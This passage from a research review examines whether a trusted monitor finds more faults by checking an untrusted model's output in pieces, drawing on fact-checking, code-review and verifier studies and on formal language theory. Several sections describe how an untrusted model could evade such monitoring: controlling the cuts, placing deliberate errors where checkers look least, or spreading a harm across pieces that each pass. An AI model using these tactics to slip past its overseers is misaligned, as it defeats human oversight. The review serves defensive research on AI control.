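Replacing the pronouns is sometimes not enough. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example in which John Smith supports government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" has no pronoun, but a checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare may call it false. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that nobody can spot this kind of gap from the claim alone, and that missing context matters only if it would change the verdict.

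Claimify's evaluation tested whether missing context changes a claim's verdict. For each extracted claim, a model wrote a second version with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence on both versions and judged both. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts disagreed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12 to 13% of the claims from three other systems. In a further 8% of Claimify's cases, the evidence supported the short claim but not the full one. For example, a search on "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a John Miller who designs buildings, when the text was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did all of this work, and some of the disagreements may come from chance differences in the search results. Still, if a monitor judges single claims, missing context will probably spoil a noticeable share of its verdicts,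 even after a system has tried to supply that context.

### How small should a claim be?

Splitting claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that someone could split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into a claim about each state, and then keep splitting until one of the claims is "California exists".

Small claims also lose their qualifications. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One older system splits this into several short facts, and the main one, that France has a population of 64.5 million, omits the year and the exclusion. A checker that looked up another year could reject it. TriQua keeps the core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as labelled qualifiers. The checker sees them together and marks the part that is wrong. If only the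 year were wrong, the sentence would get two points out of three. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but the location of the error is more useful for oversight, because a wrong date in a contract can matter as much as a wrong sum.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole, with the pronouns resolved, and splits only the complicated ones. A language model lists the people, places and things in a sentence and links each pair that the sentence directly connects. If the links connect all the items into one network, with no two items more than three links apart, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately. The system rejects the sentence if the evidence refutes any link and accepts it if the evidence supports every link. When some links remain unclear, the system rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again.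 The checker can always read the complete sentence, so splitting focuses it on one link at a time without removing context. In the paper's data, 89% of the connected networks were within the three-link limit, so most such sentences went to the checker whole.

### Kinds of shared context

A checker's prompt is shortest when it includes no shared context, but few checks work without some. In the purchase-order example, the monitor needed the $500 limit to judge even one order.

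The task statement is usually the best thing to add first. It is short, and it comes from the user, so the untrusted model could not have altered it. It also settles many references. If a user asks for celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains "John has called for peace", the checker can use the question to work out which John and which peace are meant, or at least narrow them down. Both Claimify and TriQua pass the question along for this reason.

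Giving the checker neighbouring text takes almost as little work. TriQua supplies the piece before the current one, and Metropolitansky and Larson used the five preceding sentences in most of their tests. They warn that five sentences can be too few for long lists. An item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" may describe something a company has done or something the writer thinks companies should do, and the line that makes this clear is at the top of the list, perhaps twenty items earlier.

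A summary of the whole output can give the monitor context from distant pieces, but there are problems with having either model write it. If the untrusted model writes it, that model is describing its own work, and the monitor may take the description as fact. If the trusted monitor writes it, it has to read the whole output first, which splitting was meant to avoid. It could summarise piece by piece, but errors can then build up from one summary to the next. A summary also leaves out details before anyone knows which ones will be needed to check a later piece.

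A list of assumptions is narrower. It gives the conditions a piece depends on, such as "the caller has already checked the user's password" or "all amounts are in dollars". The monitor judges the piece as if the list were true, and someone checks each entry separately at the place where it should hold. The untrusted model could write the list, as long as nobody accepts an entry without checking it. However, the model may still leave out an assumption that the piece depends on.

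With retrieval on request, the monitor starts with the piece and requests more context as needed. This works best if the monitor can name what it lacks, such as the code of a function that the piece calls. Xu and colleagues ran a related test in which software searched a long input using the user's question and gave the model only the best matches. When the task was to look up a value by its key, this raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 0.15 to 0.81 with one search method and 0.77 with another. On open questions, the same methods lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.14 and 0.38, respectively. The model could not request another search, so a monitor that can make repeated requests might do better. It would still miss a fact if nothing it has seen suggests that the fact exists.

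### Findings that depend on context

A monitor that lacks context can also list the conditions its verdict depends on. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, use this idea to look for security flaws in single functions. They argue that a plain yes or no about a single function is usually invalid. For example, a function that uses memory without checking it first may be harmless if every caller does the check, and the function's own code can't show whether they do.

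The CREED system gives a language model one function and asks it in turn what the code does, what its developer must have believed for the code to be safe, whether that belief is reasonable, and under what conditions it would fail. One function in the test cancelled a payment after checking only that the payment was still pending and belonged to the right website. The developer seems to have believed that matching the website was sufficient permission. CREED flagged this belief as unreasonable because a user of the site could cancel someone else's payment. For each flaw it finds, CREED reports the cause and the conditions under which the flaw would do harm.

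With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recently published flaws. Liu and Böhme then examined the first finding for each function by hand and found 37 real flaws and 13 false alarms. Ten of the 13 false alarms came from code that the piece left out. CREED had stated the dangerous condition correctly, but a caller or a called function prevented it. The benchmark somewhat overstates how well checking single functions works, because Liu and Böhme kept only flaws whose root cause lay inside one function.

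A finding like "unsafe unless every caller checks that the user owns the payment" gives the aggregator something specific to check, which a bare "unsafe" verdict in those ten cases would not have done. Ordinary software can list the callers, and the monitor can examine each one for that check alone. The purchase orders could work the same way. If the monitor passed each $400 order on the condition that the other orders total at most $9,600, an aggregator that checked the condition would find that they total $15,600 and stop the batch.

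Some conditions can't be checked from the code alone. CREED missed a flaw in a file-sharing program because the program's own policy was that users who may not download a file may not share it either. General security practice doesn't imply that rule. Liu and Böhme conclude that such a checker needs the application's security policy and a statement of whom it trusts. Both are short and apply to every piece, so they make good shared context.

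### Who does the cutting

The cutter determines what the monitor sees, so it must be either a fixed rule or something the operators trust. An untrusted model in this role could leave a passage out, separate two lines that are harmful only together, or rewrite a false claim as a true one. Even if the monitor judged every piece correctly, it would then miss the problem in the original output.

Cutters make such errors even without bad intent. Metropolitansky and Larson found that Claimify's claims covered about 88% of the verifiable information in their sample, while those from VeriScore, the system presented in *VERISCORE*, covered 56%. A checker would never have seen the rest. With another system, DnD, 11% of the extracted claims did not follow from the source text, so a checker would have spent time on things the text never stated. Instructions can also be faulty. Xu and colleagues had a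 language model write the instructions for each worker. On a multiple-choice question, it told each worker to concentrate on one of the four options without specifying which, so a worker who obeyed could have ignored evidence for the other three.

A fixed rule avoids most of this. Software that cuts at paragraph breaks or function boundaries behaves the same way every time, and the operators can verify that nothing is missing by joining the pieces and comparing them with the original. No such test exists for claims that a model has rewritten. If a method requires rewriting claims, a trusted model should do it, and the checker should receive the original sentence alongside each claim, as it does in ElementCheck.

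Even when software cuts the output by fixed rules, the untrusted model has some influence over the pieces, because the rules place cuts at the edges of paragraphs and functions that the model wrote. Setting a maximum length for each piece limits that influence, and so does checking the output a second time with the boundaries in different places.

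## Does checking in pieces find more faults?

Most of the evidence so far concerns tasks like finding a number in a long document, but a monitor has to find faults, and it can fail by missing one or by raising a false alarm. Splitting can easily reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other. Suppose a monitor that reads whole reports catches 60 of 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 10 of 100 good ones. When the same monitor reads single paragraphs, and the aggregator rejects any report with a flagged paragraph, it catches 80 bad reports and flags 30 good ones. That may not be an improvement, since lowering the alarm threshold on whole reports could also have raised both numbers. A fair comparison needs both numbers, but many studies publish only a score that combines them.

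### An experiment with human reviewers

Programmers usually review each other's changes before they enter a product, and they often complain about changes that serve several purposes. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2018) tested whether splitting such changes by purpose helps. The 28 volunteers (12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students) each reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files of a small Java arcade game. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and moved a method that all the enemies used into a shared parent class. The researchers had planted three defects. Half the volunteers received everything as one change, and the other half received two changes, one for each purpose.

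| | One change (14 people) | Two changes (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the fall in false alarms is significant. The two groups did equally well on questions about what the changes were for.

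The study's 28 people were too few to show whether splitting a change leads reviewers to find more defects, fewer or about the same number. The reviewers who received two changes found 0.21 fewer defects each, on average, but the spread in the data gives a rough 95% interval for the true difference of 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more. The first group found 1.4 defects each, so splitting could have reduced the number found by more than half or increased it by a quarter.

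The result for false alarms is also less secure than it looks. The effect size that di Biase and colleagues report implies that six people in the first group raised one false alarm each, against one person in the second. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for six out of 14 against one out of 14. The researchers also ran at least six tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If splitting had no effect, six independent tests would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The experiment is a reason to expect fewer false alarms from split reviews, but it needs repeating with more people.

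Screen recordings showed that the reviewers with two changes looked up the surrounding code more often, and di Biase and colleagues think this is the main reason for their greater precision. One reviewer in the other group complained that a loop never used one of its variables, when the variable controlled how many times the loop ran. If di Biase and colleagues are right, the experiment supports separating unrelated work more than it supports hiding the rest from the checker, because everyone could open any file in the project and the same person reviewed both changes. A monitor that sees one piece with little shared context has neither advantage.

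### Language models reading code

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, ran a larger test with models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They collected more than 750 files with a known security flaw, along with the repaired version of each. The flaws were of three common kinds, including path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file name to reach files they should not be able to access. The models had to identify the lines responsible for the flaw.

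The models tended to miss flaws near the end of large files. To separate the effect of position from differences between the flaws, the researchers moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different sizes. They then cut the vulnerable files into chunks of various sizes and looked for the best size for each model and kind of flaw. Adjusting the chunk size raised recall, the share of flaws that a model finds, by more than 37% on average.

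That is the clearest gain in faults found in any of these comparisons, but the 37% has no matching false-alarm rate. Sovrano and colleagues used the repaired files only in their first experiment, on whole files, so they didn't measure how often a model would flag a clean file that had been cut up, even though each extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. They also chose only flaws that could be repaired by changing a single file, which leaves out the faults that cutting is most likely to make harder to find.

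### Whole claims and single facts

The most direct comparisons come from fact-checking. The argument for splitting is that a checker can miss one false part among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that if the evidence strongly supports two of a claim's three parts, that support can outweigh the contradiction of the third, and the checker passes the whole claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes the same argument about whole responses, where correct text can surround a single error. Its splitter copies each claim word for word, because a model that paraphrases a false claim may silently correct it.

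*MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example of a single sentence where checking in pieces could help. According to the sentence, some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the source, a transcript of a conversation, the expert disagrees about labour but accepts that weather is beyond the airlines' control. A splitter turns the sentence into four facts, and the source doesn't support one of them, that experts disagree about the weather. A checker is more likely to catch the error when it looks at that fact alone.

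On average, though, splitting claims brought almost no benefit. *MiniCheck* tested eight checkers on ten fact-checking datasets, first on each claim as written and then on its separate facts, usually two to four. A split claim passed only if the checker judged that the document supported every fact in it. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-4, then the strongest checker, went from 75.3% to 75.6%. Of the seven specialised checkers, four improved, by up to 1.2 points, and three got worse, by up to 3.3. The researchers advised against splitting claims until it brought a clear benefit, since it required two to four times as many checks.

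Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the share of bad claims missed and the share of good claims flagged, but an overseer may consider one failure worse than the other. A checker that passes every good claim and catches half the bad ones scores 75%, and so does one that catches every bad claim but flags half the good ones. A gain of 0.3 points could therefore hide a real change in how many bad claims the checker caught.

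### Weak checkers gain more than strong ones

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated why some researchers had reported gains from splitting and others had reported losses. They combined three splitting methods with several checkers. Two of the methods came from *FActScore* and *VERISCORE*, described in the last section, and the third came from WiCE, a dataset of claims taken from Wikipedia. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

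| Checker and material | Whole | FActScore split | WiCE split | VeriScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B, Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 71.1 | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B, ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 67.3 |

On the Wikipedia claims, which average 34 tokens, the weak checker AlignScore gained about two points from two of the methods. MiniCheck was far better on the same claims, and every method made it worse, by up to nine points. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. This is encouraging for a trusted monitor, which is weak by design, but AlignScore scored only 55% on whole claims, which is close to guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The last row also doesn't fit the pattern, since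 GPT-4o mini was the stronger checker of the ChatGPT answers and still gained two points from one method.

Splitting would look much more successful in the third row if Hu and colleagues had reported only F1, a score that combines the share of one class of items that a checker finds with the share of its findings that are right. With the WiCE method, MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers rose from 48 to 68, but its balanced accuracy rose by only two points. A change like that mostly means that the checker's threshold for flagging answers moved, and that it became little better at telling good answers from bad ones.

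Hu and colleagues explain their results with a short formula. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k. Checking the whole gives

accuracy on the whole = A(whole) × (1 − e),

where e is the chance that the search returns misleading evidence. Splitting gives

accuracy with splitting = A(part) × (1 − E),

where E covers both the errors of the splitter and the misleading evidence that builds up over many searches. Splitting pays if the rise from A(whole) to A(part) exceeds what the extra noise takes away. With invented numbers, let e be 5% and E be 15%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.70 on the whole to 0.85 on the parts goes from about 0.67 to 0.72 overall. A strong checker that rises from 0.90 to 0.94 falls from about 0.86 to 0.80.

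Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of noise separately, so the formula is more a way of thinking about the trade-off than a tested law. They did vary the length of the input, by joining one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat's answers into one text. GPT-4o then split each text into a set number of parts. With one sentence, F1 fell from 0.94 for the whole text to 0.85 when it was split into nine parts. With five sentences, F1 rose from 0.75 for the whole text to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. With nine sentences, the best F1 was 0.73 with six parts, compared with 0.62 for the whole text. At every length, the best number of parts was no larger than the number of sentences.

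A second test of length is weaker evidence. Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before each one, and splitting then helped slightly instead of hurting. But MiniCheck's accuracy on the whole texts dropped from 80.0% to 55.5%, and the best split reached only 56.5%. The researchers also kept the original labels, although an added sentence might have been unsupported, so some of the verdicts counted as errors may have been correct for the longer text.

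### Errors that the splitter adds

Hu and colleagues then examined cases that a checker had judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly when split into parts. They found four kinds of splitting error: the splitter left something out, made a claim ambiguous, broke a simple fact into too many fragments, or changed the meaning. In one example, a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, contains a sentence about how its success will depend on factors including its performance in combat. FActScore's method produced the claim that "one factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the factor affects. VeriScore's method dropped the sentence.

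These errors seem to account for much of the loss. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for and repair such errors in each split, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers, slightly above the 65.3% it scored on whole answers. With VeriScore's method, which had caused fewer problems, the repair added only one point. So poor splitting can make checking in pieces less accurate than checking whole answers, even with the same checker and evidence.

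Newer splitters appear to make fewer mistakes. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the original text supported only 86% of the claims one method produced. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One claim misstated its source, and another 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits, most of them minor. Correcting them changed the average score over all 120 by 0.006, though an average can hide a serious error in a single claim. In both 2026 papers the researchers were evaluating their own systems, and the texts differ too much for a strict comparison over time.

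Splitting too little also causes errors, because it allows the same masking that splitting should prevent. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that when several statements stayed together in one piece, the checker tended to pass them all even when the evidence supported only some.

### Matching the evidence to the piece

Even a faithful split may not help if the checker lacks the right evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this by varying the evidence supplied with each part. On the PHEMEPlus dataset, splitting raised F1 by 0.06 and balanced accuracy by 0.05 when each part had its own matching evidence. The gain almost disappeared when the evidence for the whole claim was repeated beside each part instead. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting with this repeated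 evidence lowered F1 by 0.07.

For a trusted monitor, the equivalent of matching evidence is shared context chosen for the piece, such as the code that calls a function. Repeating a general project description beside every piece would not replace that context. This fits the code-review experiment, in which the more precise reviewers kept looking things up.

Research on numerical claims suggests that splitting claims helps less now that models have improved. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting numerical claims improved F1 by 31.6%. About 18 months later, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reported that splitting them into yes-or-no questions lowered performance. Some of the questions were about side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The later system also generated several lines of reasoning about each claim and selected among them. These already covered different aspects of the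 claim, so the separate questions added little. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the change is consistent with the finding that stronger checkers gain less from splitting.

### Judging the steps or judging the answer

Reasoning has natural pieces, and researchers have compared step-by-step checking with a single overall verdict for several years. *ScalePRM* (2025) sets out the usual formats. An answer-level verifier receives a problem with its solution and replies yes or no to the question of whether the answer is correct. A step-level verifier marks every step as correct or incorrect and then gives a final verdict. In a third format, the verifier writes out its reasons before marking each step. (The technical names are outcome reward model and process reward model, because developers also use the scores as rewards in training.)

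Checking the steps and checking the final result can give different verdicts. Suppose a solver has to find x from 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. The solver miscopies the equation as 5x = 6x + 14, then makes a second sign error that brings the answer back to x = 14. A check of the answer passes this solution, but a check of the steps should reject it. The opposite happens with AI agents. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds the right product and then meets a login page it can't get past. The agent earns full marks for its steps because it did everything properly, but the user still has no product. The paper recommends scoring the steps and the result separately.

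Checking an agent's steps can also help an overseer find faults that the final result doesn't reveal. For example, an agent may book exactly the flight the user asked for but also sign the user up for unwanted insurance along the way.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison, though now dated. It trained step-level and answer-level verifiers from GPT-4 to judge solutions to competition mathematics. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. At test time, another model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each verifier picked the one it rated highest. The step-level verifier's pick had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of the answer-level verifier's. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, step-level selection got 72.9% right, answer-level selection 63.8%, and a simple vote among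 the solutions 61.3%.

The two large verifiers had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues added a smaller experiment in which only the form of the feedback differed. Step-level feedback again produced the better verifier. Part of its advantage is that it marks the first wrong step, whereas a label on the answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Answer-level labels can also mark a solution as good when it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Earlier work cited in the paper had found the two kinds of feedback about equally effective on grade-school mathematics, so the advantage may depend on hard problems with many steps.

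None of this shows that a verifier does better when it sees only part of the output. Lightman's step-level verifier read the whole solution in a single pass and scored each step with all the earlier steps in view. Both verifiers in the experiment could see the whole solution, and they differed in how they were trained and queried. The result supports asking for many small verdicts, which an overseer can do without hiding any of the output. The experiment also measured how well a verifier picks the best of many attempts, so it doesn't give the share of faults found or the false alarm rate.

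### Step-level verifiers since 2023

The advantage of checking step by step has not held up well outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained step-level and answer-level verifiers under the same conditions, each in one version that only outputs a score and another that writes out its reasoning first. In mathematics, the step-level score-only verifier did better than the answer-level one, as in earlier work. Across 14 fields that included law and health as well as mathematics, the two score-only verifiers did about equally well. Among the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, the answer-level one improved results in every field, and the step-level one did clearly worse.

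Lee and colleagues give two reasons. First, a verifier's errors on single steps build up over a long solution. Second, longer solutions contain more mistakes that the solver later notices and corrects, and a verifier that stops at the first wrong step rejects such a solution even though its answer is right.

Whether that rejection is a mistake depends on what the steps do. A corrected slip in a calculation does no harm, so flagging it is a false alarm. But an agent that sends a customer's data to the wrong address can't undo the error by sending the data to the right address afterwards. The case for checking each step is therefore stronger for actions than for calculations.

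The second reason is the training data. Expert labels for single steps in law or medicine are expensive, so a model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced them, and it made mistakes. For the verifiers that write out their reasoning, Lee and colleagues kept only training examples whose verdicts agreed with the labels. Answer-level examples had to match on only one verdict, while step-level examples had to match on every step up to the first error, which is harder for long solutions. This filter left 94,156 step-level examples and 171,780 answer-level ones, and it changed the mix of solution lengths. Their result therefore partly reflects the difficulty of getting good labels for steps, and better labels could change it.

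Training verifiers on a different kind of label may already help. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains its verifier to judge whether each step follows coherently from the ones before it, whereas earlier verifiers learned to judge whether each step was correct in itself. The paper reports consistent gains outside mathematics, where previous step-level verifiers had struggled. Here too, the improvement came from using more of the connections between pieces.

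Other recent results suggest that attention to steps helps, but they don't settle which kind of verdict is better. In *PRIME* (2026), a model was rewarded during training either for a correct answer alone or for a correct answer with sound reasoning. The second rule raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.1% to 41.7%, which the researchers attribute to fewer rewards for lucky guesses. This improved the model's problem-solving, but not necessarily its ability to find faults. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used the same verifier to choose among an agent's possible next actions, which improved the agent's results, and to choose among finished solutions, which raised the score on a software-repair benchmark from 23.5% to 33.0%. The two uses were tested on different tasks, so the results don't show which works better.

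The distinction between checking steps and checking answers is becoming blurred, because a model that gives only a yes or no on the final answer can still reason through every step of the solution first. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a verifier only for correct verdicts on the answer. This still improved its checks of single steps, because a verifier that judges the steps accurately is more likely to be right about the answer. Lee's answer-level verifier also wrote out its reasoning, which may explain why it did so well. A capable monitor can divide up the checking by itself while seeing the whole output, though the last sections gave reasons to doubt that a weak one can do this on a long text.

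### Honest errors and deliberate ones

Fewer tests use untrusted output. In one, *Factor(T,U)*, Sandoval and Rushing report that measured safety improved when a trusted model split up coding tasks, mainly because this made monitoring better.

Nearly all the other evidence concerns honest errors, which occur where the author's knowledge or attention failed. An author who makes errors deliberately can put them where a checker is least likely to notice. A chatbot could misstate a date that few checkers would look up, and a programmer could leave a security check out of a function where nobody would miss it. Some deceptive outputs contain no false statement at all. One of the three defects in the code-review experiment escaped all but one reviewer in either group, and an author who wanted a defect to survive would try to write only defects of that kind.

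Lightman and colleagues came closer to this problem than most. They mainly showed their human labellers wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, and they estimate that this made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels for randomly chosen solutions. But these were honest mistakes that nobody had written to fool the verifier.

The difference can reverse a comparison. Take two invented checkers, one that reads pieces and one that reads the whole:

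| | Reads pieces | Reads the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Catches faults that lie within one piece | 90% | 60% |
| Catches faults spread over several pieces | 10% | 40% |
| Catches honest errors, 90% of them within one piece | 82% | 58% |
| Catches deliberate faults, all spread over several pieces | 10% | 40% |

A checker that reads the output in pieces would do much better in a test on honest errors, but an untrusted model that knew how the company checked its work could make that checker the worse choice.

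## What can no single piece show?

The hypothetical checker at the end of the last section caught 10% of the faults that were spread over several pieces. A better monitor might not catch more, because some faults leave every piece looking just as it would in a harmless output. No monitor can detect those faults by judging each piece separately.

### Same verdicts, same decision

Suppose someone cuts an output x into pieces x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The monitor gives each piece a verdict v(xᵢ), and the aggregator applies some rule f to the list of verdicts:

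decision on x = f(v(x₁), v(x₂), …, v(xₙ)).

If another output y, also in n pieces, has v(yᵢ) = v(xᵢ) for every i, the aggregator receives the same list for both outputs and so makes the same decision. If x is harmless and y is harmful, that decision is wrong for one of them.

The purchase orders provide such a pair. The 40 orders of $400 came to $16,000 and broke the $10,000 limit, while 40 orders of $200 would have come to $8,000 and stayed within it. The monitor correctly passes every order in either batch, so the aggregator receives the same forty passes and can't tell the batches apart. It can approve both and overspend, or stop both and block a legitimate one. A more capable aggregator would not help, and neither would a more accurate monitor, since its verdicts are already correct.

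Randomness doesn't help either. If the monitor errs equally often on $200 and $400 orders, both batches have the same chance of being stopped. In a test made up of such pairs, the share of bad batches the system catches equals its false alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The argument holds only if verdicts leave out the amounts, because an aggregator that also received them could tell the two batches apart. So for any rule, the useful question is how much information about the pieces the aggregator needs to apply it.

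### Rules about strings

Formal language theory has an exact answer for simple cases. It is the mathematical study of "languages", which are sets of strings, and here the language is the set of acceptable outputs. In the 1971 book *Counter-Free Automata*, Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert studied languages that a reader can recognise through a small window. Rogers and Pullum (2011), in *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy*, review the theory as a basis for designing experiments on the sound patterns that people and animals can recognise.

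Let k be the length of the window, and let Fₖ(w) be the set of all k-letter windows in the string w, with markers added for the start and end of the string. The theory distinguishes two kinds of rule:

- A rule is *strictly local* if there is a fixed list G of approved windows, and w is acceptable exactly when every window in Fₖ(w) is on the list. This corresponds to a monitor that judges each piece alone and an aggregator that rejects the output if any piece fails.
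- A rule is *locally testable* if any two strings x and y with Fₖ(x) = Fₖ(y) are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. Here the aggregator may know the complete set of windows that occur, but not how often they occur or where.

The definition of a locally testable rule follows the argument about equal verdicts, but uses the set of windows instead of the list of verdicts. Rogers and Pullum also give the converse, that if strings with the same set of windows always have the same status, then some combination of checks for whether particular windows occur settles the rule. The theory can therefore show when an aggregator has enough information as well as when it has too little.

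The table uses windows of three letters, with x as harmless filler.

| Rule | Acceptable | Forbidden | What the aggregator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B never both occur | Axx and xxB | AxxB | Which windows occur |
| A comes before B | xxAxxBxx | xxBxxAxx | Where the windows occur |
| There is at most one A | xxAxx | xxAxxAxx | How often each window occurs |

A company might forbid employees from approving their own payment requests. Let A be Kim's request, B be Kim's approval of it, and x be any other action. The forbidden string AxxB contains two three-action windows, Axx and xxB, and each also occurs in an acceptable string. Start and end markers don't help, since one acceptable string begins the same way as AxxB and another ends the same way. A monitor that checks one window at a time therefore has to approve every window. But an aggregator that records which windows occurred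 can reject the string once it has one window containing A and another containing B.

A rule that something must be present has the same difficulty. If a report must mention a drug's side effects somewhere, a page that omits them is no reason to reject the report, because another page might mention them. Rogers and Pullum prove that no strictly local rule can require a letter to occur at least once in a string whose other letters are unrestricted. An aggregator that has the set of windows can easily check whether the letter occurred.

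Checking the order of events requires more information. Suppose A is an approval, B is a payment, and the approval must come first. The strings xxAxxBxx and xxBxxAxx contain the same six three-character windows, once each. An aggregator given every window and its exact count still couldn't determine whether the payment came before the approval. It needs positions, dates or some other record of order.

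The purchase orders are a case of the last rule, in which only the count differs. The strings xxAxx and xxAxxAxx have the same set of three windows, but counting how often each window occurs separates them. The count can stop at a fixed threshold. Beauquier and Pin's *Languages and scanners* compares this to the way small children count, with every number above a certain point being "big". If orders come in whole dollars, an aggregator never needs to count past 10,001 orders of the same amount, because even 10,001 orders of $1 would break the limit. The budget is a fairly easy global property to check, since the orders can come in any sequence.

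For some rules, no fixed threshold is enough. Suppose a command turns backups on if they are off, and off if they are on. Whether backups are running at the end depends on whether the number of such commands is odd or even. Rogers and Pullum show that an aggregator can't determine this by counting to a threshold, even if it also knows the order of events. It needs a tally that it updates from the beginning of the record to the end.

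Longer windows don't remove these limits, since the same examples work for any k with enough filler between the letters. A window as long as the entire output would be enough to check every rule, but then the monitor would be reading the whole output. Real pieces are passages of text rather than windows of letters, and a monitor can understand a paragraph in ways that a list of approved windows can't. But the theorems concern information, and understanding one page better doesn't supply a fact that appears only on another.

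Checking pieces separately has the same limits whether a harm is spread over them by accident or on purpose. An honest buyer can accidentally exceed a budget over several purchases. If an untrusted model deliberately spread a harm over several pieces, a long record of passed pieces would be no evidence that the whole was safe.

### True statements in a false order

Readers often infer who caused what from the order of events in a story. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent towards her. In the true account, the violence came first, and the breakup and Amy's outing with John came later. A misleading account uses the same events but puts the outing before the violence, so that Amy seems to have provoked it. A checker that takes the statements one at a time will find each one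 true.

Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 cases of this kind, which the researchers made from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into a list of events. An algorithm then shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new summary by adding one event at a time, with the instruction that each happened after the previous ones. The researchers measured how far an order had changed by

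shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events.

A story with six events has 15 pairs of events. Swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair, so the shuffle degree is 1/15, or about 0.07. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, with shuffle degrees ranging from 0.80–0.90, the easiest to notice, down to 0.05–0.15. Two people checked 200 of the shuffled summaries by hand and found the events intact in at least 98% at each level and the meaning changed in at least 96%.

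The researchers then tested how well checkers given the source text could separate true summaries from shuffled ones. The table gives the AUROC for three methods, all using GPT-4o mini.

| What the model checks | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, with FActScore's method | 0.5085 | 0.4965 | 0.5045 |
| The whole summary at once | 0.6877 | 0.5857 | 0.6423 |
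| Single facts and the order of events | 0.6906 | 0.5787 | 0.6525 |

The argument about equal verdicts predicts the result for single facts. Nearly all the facts in a shuffled summary are true, so it gets about the same high score as the original, and the checker does no better than guessing. Two checkers that judged whole sentences did slightly better, at 0.56 and 0.57, perhaps because one sentence can contain two events and the link between them.

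The model also did badly when it read the whole summary. Its AUROC was 0.64, which means it ranked more than a third of the pairs the wrong way round, counting ties as half. The smallest models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 even on whole summaries. Giving a small trusted monitor the whole output may therefore not fix the problem, because the monitor may be unable to use the information it contains.

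The scores for checkers that read the whole text should improve with better models. The models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, so 0.64 is weak evidence of what a strong model could do now. The 0.50 for single facts should not improve, because even a checker with perfect judgement would find every fact true.

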